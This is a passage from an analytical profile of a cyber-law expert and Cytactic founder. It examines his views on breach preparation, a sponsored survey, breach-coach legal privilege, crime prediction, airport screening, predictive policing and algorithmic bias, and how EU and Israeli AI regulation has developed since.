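He made the argument more fully in a Jerusalem Post article on the threats of 2025. He wrote that wars had made ordinary businesses into targets. Criminals had automated their attacks so they could run many at once, and had found ways to extort the same victim several times. Attackers could use AI as a new tool and also target the AI systems that companies were installing. In smart buildings, an intruder might stop the lifts or interfere with fire controls. Many organisations also depended on the same few suppliers, so one failure could spread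 to all of them even without an attack, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

He concluded that better detection would not be enough. He said organisations should move from "reactive response to proactive preparation", test their plans regularly and make sure everyone knows their role. The wording is similar to that of his dissertation, but his aim has changed from preventing offences to limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

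Most of this is sensible, but he goes too far when he writes that the price of being unprepared is "invariably higher" than the cost of preparation. If a company has a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, and the attack would cost $5 million without preparation and $3 million with it, preparation saves an average of $200,000 a year. A programme that costs $100,000 a year is then worth buying, but one that costs $300,000 is not, unless regulators or insurers require it.

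Cytactic has tried to supply evidence for the argument with a survey. In August 2025 the research firm TrendCandy questioned 480 senior American cyber security leaders for the company. Cytactic's *70% of Security Leaders Say Internal Misalignment Creates More Chaos* (2025) gives the main results:

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Internal misalignment caused more chaos than the attacker | 70% |
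| They had faced a major incident they had never rehearsed | 57% |
| Responsibility for decisions changed during an incident | 54% |
| They delayed critical action because nobody knew who had the final say | 41% |
| AI assistance could have prevented at least one major error | 93% |

The questions about rehearsals and delays are the most useful, because they concern things that happened. The 93% figure is much weaker, because respondents had to imagine how a past crisis would have gone with a kind of product that the survey's sponsor sells. All the respondents worked in IT, and chief executives might have given a different account of who caused the confusion.

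Some of the coverage overstated the main result. Bloomberg Law's *Security Execs Say Internal Mayhem Makes Cyber Attacks Worse* (2025) reported that bureaucracy and turf wars cause more "damage" than attackers do, but Cytactic's finding was about chaos. The attacker still causes the crisis that a company then mismanages, and a company that handles an attack calmly can still lose millions of customer records.

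### Breach coaches and legal privilege

In a May 2023 CTech article, Kozlovski and Ido Kenan recommended that companies use a breach coach, a lawyer who directs the response to a cyberattack. They wanted companies to respond quickly but not rashly, with corporate lawyers and cyber crisis experts working together. The idea combined Kozlovski's legal and business interests, since by then he had a commercial interest in crisis services as well as a background in corporate law.

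One advantage they gave was attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice. After a breach, for example, an investigator might write that the company had ignored a security warning for six months. If the IT department ordered the report, customers who sue the company can usually demand a copy. If a lawyer ordered it in order to advise the company, the company has a better argument for keeping it confidential.

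But the protection has limits. Privilege covers communications, not the facts behind them, so customers can still ask when the company received the warning. Privilege also does not cancel a legal duty to report the breach. And a company cannot make an ordinary business document privileged just by sending it through a lawyer.

American courts have looked closely at why a company wanted a report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach, even though outside lawyers had directed the work. The bank already had a contract with the investigator, and the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators. In 2015 a court in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the documents from an investigation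 it had run for its lawyers. Target had run another investigation for ordinary business purposes. Both rulings depended partly on a related American protection for documents that a party prepares for litigation, and Israeli courts apply their own rules.

These limits are a problem for products like Cytactic's. CrowdStrike advertises "auditable records" and a single workflow for security, legal, communications and executive teams. That should help the teams coordinate, but a record that many departments use for everyday management is harder to present as confidential legal advice. A customer might have to keep its discussions with lawyers outside the shared system, which would bring back some of the fragmentation the product is meant to remove.

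Breach coaching is also in tension with Kozlovski's earlier work. He wanted the police to keep detailed logs and let outsiders inspect them, while a breach coach helps a company keep some of its records from outsiders. The two positions are compatible, since police have powers that companies lack and clients need to speak frankly to their lawyers. But in his writing on policing he also worried about private firms that monitor people without having to account for it. When one of those firms loses its customers' data, the records that legal privilege protects may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

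## What has he said about AI, crime prediction and algorithmic decisions?

Kozlovski made most of his known public remarks on AI in 2018 and 2019, when he was a partner at Herzog Fox & Neeman, before he founded Cytactic. He mainly discussed software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime, repay a loan or succeed in a job. Most of the remarks are known only from short news reports, which may omit some of his caveats.

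### Why he thinks deterrence has failed

Crime prediction uses data about people, places or transactions to estimate where an offence is likely or who may commit one. Kozlovski's fullest case for it appears in the South China Morning Post article *Minority Report-style crime prevention with artificial intelligence is fast becoming reality* (2019), based on a group interview at his firm's Tel Aviv offices. In Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Kozlovski said this was "becoming a reality" because software could already detect abnormal behaviour and profile likely offenders.

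He based his argument on an "economic formula" for deterrence, a version of one that the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968:

expected cost of a crime = penalty × chance of capture

Suppose a theft brings in $10,000 and the penalty is $100,000. If police catch one thief in five, the expected cost is $20,000, and a thief who cares only about money won't steal. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected cost is $1,000 and the average theft makes a profit of $9,000. The break-even point is a 10% chance of capture.

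Legislators can make up for a low chance of capture with a higher penalty, but only up to a point. If the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million, which few thieves could pay, and if it is zero, no penalty would be enough. Kozlovski thought the chance was close to zero for transnational organised crime. According to LawFuel's *How Big Data and AI Can Help Manage 'Big Crime'*, he told a New York conference that criminals can move stolen money as cryptocurrency and communicate in ways that investigators often cannot tap. He told the South China Morning Post that with "zero deterrence", crime becomes "very rational". He concluded, as he had in his dissertation, that prevention must take over from punishment.

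He exaggerated the problem. Police arrest and extradite some international cybercriminals, so the chance of capture is low but not zero. He also said that most of the crime that "really affects our lives" is transnational, but this overlooks domestic violence, assault and most burglary, where the offender usually lives nearby and deterrence can still work.

The formula is also a better argument for prevention in general than for profiling. If a bank blocks 95% of attempted $10,000 thefts, the average attempt brings in only $500. The chance of capture is still 1% and the expected cost is still $1,000, so theft no longer pays. The bank could block these thefts by studying its customers' behaviour or by adding a second step to the login, and neither method requires the police to decide who is likely to become a criminal.

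### Credit card fraud

Grosman-Ezrahi's *Monitoring Changes in Breath Rate Can Prevent Terror* reports that Kozlovski used card fraud as an example at an Israeli conference on video analysis when he was a partner at JVP. He said software compares each purchase with the customer's history, including the computer and email address they normally use and their usual monthly spending. If something looks unusual, the bank phones the customer before the payment goes through.

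He told the South China Morning Post that such systems had made successful card fraud "negligible, almost zero", although criminals were selling hundreds of millions of card records "every second". That rate cannot be right, since they would sell every payment card in the world within minutes. Whether fraud was negligible depends on whether it is measured as a share of spending or as a total. The Nilson Report, a payments industry newsletter, put worldwide card fraud losses at $27.85 billion in 2018, or about 7 cents for every $100 spent.

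Criminals can also change their methods. A thief who can no longer use a stolen card number may trick the customer into making the payment, so the device, location and password all look normal.

Still, the example supports his main point, because losses would almost certainly be much higher without these checks. Card payments are unusually well suited to prediction because fraud happens often enough for the software to learn from it, customers soon tell the bank whether an alarm was correct, and a false alarm usually takes only a phone call to resolve. Spam filters, which Kozlovski also mentioned, have similar advantages.

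### Screening travellers with FAST

Airport screening has almost none of these advantages. Kozlovski's example was Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), a US Department of Homeland Security project that aimed to detect "malicious intent" with cameras and other sensors. The sensors measured signs such as sweating, rapid breathing, eye movement and changes in voice, and software compared them with those of a calm person.

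The South China Morning Post is probably wrong to describe FAST as "deployed in places like federal buildings and airports". The department's 2008 privacy assessment described research on volunteers, and in 2011 a spokesman said the work was preliminary and there were no plans to deploy it. The newspaper does not name any airport or building that used it later. Grosman-Ezrahi's article also describes automation as a goal, with security staff at Israel's Ben-Gurion Airport doing some of the checks themselves.

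The reporter wrote the sentence, so the mistake may not be Kozlovski's. It may come from confusion with a separate American programme that trained airport officers to look for suspicious behaviour. That programme was widely used, but in 2013 Congress's audit office recommended limiting its funding because there was little evidence that it worked.

Grosman-Ezrahi gives FAST's accuracy as about 85%, without specifying whether this refers to attackers, innocent people or both. If it applies equally to both, and there are ten attackers among one million travellers, the results would be:

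| | Attackers | Innocent travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 or 9 | about 150,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 or 2 | about 850,000 |

Only about one flagged traveller in 17,600 would be an attacker. Guards who spent five minutes on each flagged person would need 12,500 hours to reach eight or nine attackers, and might not recognise them. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a machine that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999% of the time.

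The system would still be better than choosing people at random. A random search of 15% of travellers would include one or two of the ten attackers, while FAST would pick out eight or nine. That could be useful if the next check were quick and harmless. But FAST would find that many only if the 85% figure held in a real airport, where people also sweat and breathe fast because they are late or afraid of flying. Researchers have very few real attackers to test such a system on, so they rely largely on volunteers who are pretending.

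Kozlovski also told the South China Morning Post about cameras in some American dormitories that detect a man following a woman to her room. The system can turn on the corridor lights as a warning, and digital data can show whether the two are friends on Facebook. A false alarm would do little harm, but the system would have to identify both people and look up their relationship. He mentioned China's social credit system as a way to build risk profiles that might help police. The article does not include his opinion of that system.

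### The case against predictive policing

In *Predicting crime with technology*, Kozlovski (2018) wrote about predictive policing for the magazine Maize, which introduced the article by claiming that technology is surpassing people's ability to predict. But in an experiment from the same week, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found that volunteers from the internet did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The volunteers had read only a short description of each defendant.

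Predictions about places are easier to defend than predictions about people. In *Policing Predictive Policing*, Ferguson (2017) describes how American police moved from the first to the second. They began with property crime, using the times and places of past burglaries and car thefts to choose which blocks to patrol, a method with a fairly strong basis in research. They then applied the method to violent crime without equivalent studies, and later used social networks to identify individuals who might shoot someone or be shot. Ferguson considers forecasts about individuals "far more troubling".

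Bad data, one of the nine problems Ferguson examines, can make a prediction appear to confirm itself. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have always patrolled one of them more and so have made more arrests there. The software predicts more crime in that district, police return and make still more arrests, and the records seem to show that the software was right. Card fraud software has less of this problem because customers report fraud whether or not the bank was looking for it.

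Some police forces have abandoned these tools. Santa Cruz, California, which Ferguson cites as an early adopter, banned predictive policing in 2020. Chicago stopped using its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in November 2019. An evaluation of an early version had found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims but more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

*To police the future, from data to deployment* (Allen, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, examines how police use the predictions. It draws on 11 interviews with police staff and academics in England, 26 earlier studies and the records of 76 items from West Midlands Police's ethics committee. Allen concludes that predictive policing is "inherently fragile". A force needs good data, a sound model and officers who use the results sensibly.

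### Disclosure and three cases of bias

Kozlovski discussed some of these dangers at a Tel Aviv conference in November 2019. According to CTech's *Algorithms That Affect People's Lives Should Be Transparent, Says Cyber Law Expert*, he wanted companies and public agencies to reveal the data behind their algorithms' decisions, so that people could appeal or sue when an algorithm was faulty. He gave three US examples, but CTech does not name the systems.

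**Prisoner release.** Kozlovski said that authorities had used a ranking of prisoners' likelihood of reoffending to decide who could move to house arrest, and that the data proved outdated or inaccurate. The best-known dispute over this kind of scoring, about a tool called COMPAS, concerned racial bias, a harder problem than old data. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

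Both can be true. In this invented example, a program scores 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |

A flag is right 60% of the time in each group, so by that test the program is fair. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people in Group A who will not reoffend (20 of 50), and only 10% of those in Group B who will not (8 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot pass both tests. Correcting the database would not settle which test matters more.

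**Child welfare.** Kozlovski's second case was software that helps social services decide whether a child is at risk. He said it relied on decades-old assumptions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the best-known program of this kind since 2016. Its critics have focused on its use of public records, which contain more about poor families because those families depend more on public services. A family that pays for private treatment may have the same problems without appearing in the data.

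**Credit scores.** He also said that women tended to get lower credit ratings because of outdated assumptions about their careers. Of the three claims, this one describes American practice least accurately. Federal law has banned sex discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and the standard FICO score does not use a person's sex, job or salary. But a lender's own model can use income, so it can reproduce pay differences between men and women. Apple's credit card faced accusations of sex bias in the month of his talk, but New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

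CTech also reports him saying that "from now on" every AI project in the United States must have its database checked for consistent bias. No federal law required this. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2019 would have made large companies assess their automated systems, but it did not pass. He may have been referring to that bill, or CTech may have reported a recommendation as a rule. The White House came closer to such a requirement in March 2024, when it told federal agencies to check for discrimination in AI that affects people's rights. That order did not cover private companies, and the next administration replaced it in 2025.

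### Bank loans and job ratings

A year earlier, Kozlovski described the spread of similar systems in banks and workplaces. Herzog Fox & Neeman (2018) summarised an interview he gave to the Israeli army's radio station about banks that use AI to "spy on their customers" before offering them loans. The summary is unclear about whether this practice was already common, because it moves from the present tense to saying that AI "will be monitoring" social media to judge the risk of a loan.

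The following month, he told a human resources conference that companies were collecting information about people throughout their careers and turning it into ratings. Gazit (2018), in *Human Rating Gains Popularity in the Israeli Job Market, Says Venture Capitalist*, reports his prediction that these ratings could soon dictate who gets hired. Kozlovski said that Uber, for example, had asked to see potential drivers' social media accounts to assess their personalities. Other employers rated their staff on teamwork and personal growth, and the results affected promotion.

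Gazit does not report whether Kozlovski approved of this. An applicant who never learns about a bad rating cannot correct it, which is the same problem as in his later examples of bias. Shared ratings could also follow someone from job to job, doing more harm to their career than one unfair manager at a single company could.

### Does his support for profiling fit with his call for transparency?

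Kozlovski's prisoner example is itself a case of crime prediction, so in 2019 he presented the same basic idea as a success in one setting and a source of injustice in another.

He can believe without contradiction that prediction is useful and that some databases are bad. Disclosure would help people find the bad ones, and it fits his earlier argument for reviewing police work after the fact.

But some profiling works only if people do not know what the system is looking for. If a bank published its exact rules for detecting fraud, thieves could adjust their purchases to avoid being caught. An attacker who knew that an airport measured sweating and breathing might take a sedative. And someone who misses a flight because of a secret score may never find out that there was a decision they could appeal.

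The two positions are compatible for loans, jobs and prisoner release, because the person knows about the decision and can be shown the grounds for it safely. A bank, for example, can let an applicant see that it has her income wrong without helping anyone to cheat. The positions conflict in covert screening, where an independent auditor could inspect the system in confidence, as Kozlovski proposed for police software, but the traveller would lose the personal right of appeal that he called for in 2019. Neither the interview nor the report of his talk covers how he would choose between them.

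Disclosure to individuals would also miss some bias. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan might find no errors in her file. To discover that the bank treats women worse, she would have to compare thousands of files, which she cannot see and which contain other people's private information. A regulator would have to make that comparison.

### The law since 2019

Kozlovski told a London conference in September 2019 that "the law is not ready yet" for new technologies (Ravet, 2019, *Infrastructure Needed to Embrace Technology Is Lacking, Says Cyber Law Expert*). He complained that outdated regulation remained in place while the private sector led innovation. Legislators have since filled some of the gaps, most extensively in the European Union.

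Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, and software that looks for suspicious transactions can also fall outside it. Kozlovski's card fraud example would therefore probably be legal, while a list of likely criminals based only on their traits would not. FAST is harder to classify because it takes readings from a person's body at one moment and does not build a profile over time.

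The act classes most AI for credit scoring and hiring as high risk. Companies must check their data for bias and keep records, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In lending, American law already gives people some of what Kozlovski wanted. A lender must give its main reasons for refusing credit, and consumers can see their credit reports and dispute mistakes.

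Israel has taken a lighter approach. A committee of ministries and financial regulators has published recommendations on AI in finance, which the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande summarises in *AI Use in the Financial Sector*. The committee wants banks to explain individual decisions in which AI played a material part, and to test the results for bias. It also wants them to train credit-risk models only on relevant and lawful data, which could limit the use of social media that Kozlovski described in 2018.

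In other ways the committee would give companies more freedom than European law does. It would let AI make some decisions alone, without requiring banks to offer a human alternative. It would also let companies train AI, without asking for consent again, on personal data they have already collected, which would probably require a change in Israel's privacy law. Kozlovski asked for more than an explanation, since he wanted people to see the underlying data. The committee's proposals are recommendations, but Barnea Jaffa Lande expects regulators to make at least some of them binding.

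### His more recent statements

Kozlovski's known comments on AI since 2023 are mostly about its use in cyberattacks and in responding to them. Searches in English and Hebrew found no statement by him from 2023 to 2026 on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on people losing control of advanced AI.

Kozlovski has discussed how people can lose control of ordinary devices. In an interview with the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker (Sasson, 2025, *During a cyberattack there is chaos and stress*), he described Israelis whose Chinese drones stopped working during the war because the manufacturer had marked Israel as a no-fly zone. He said the owners thought they controlled the drones, but the manufacturer could disable them remotely.
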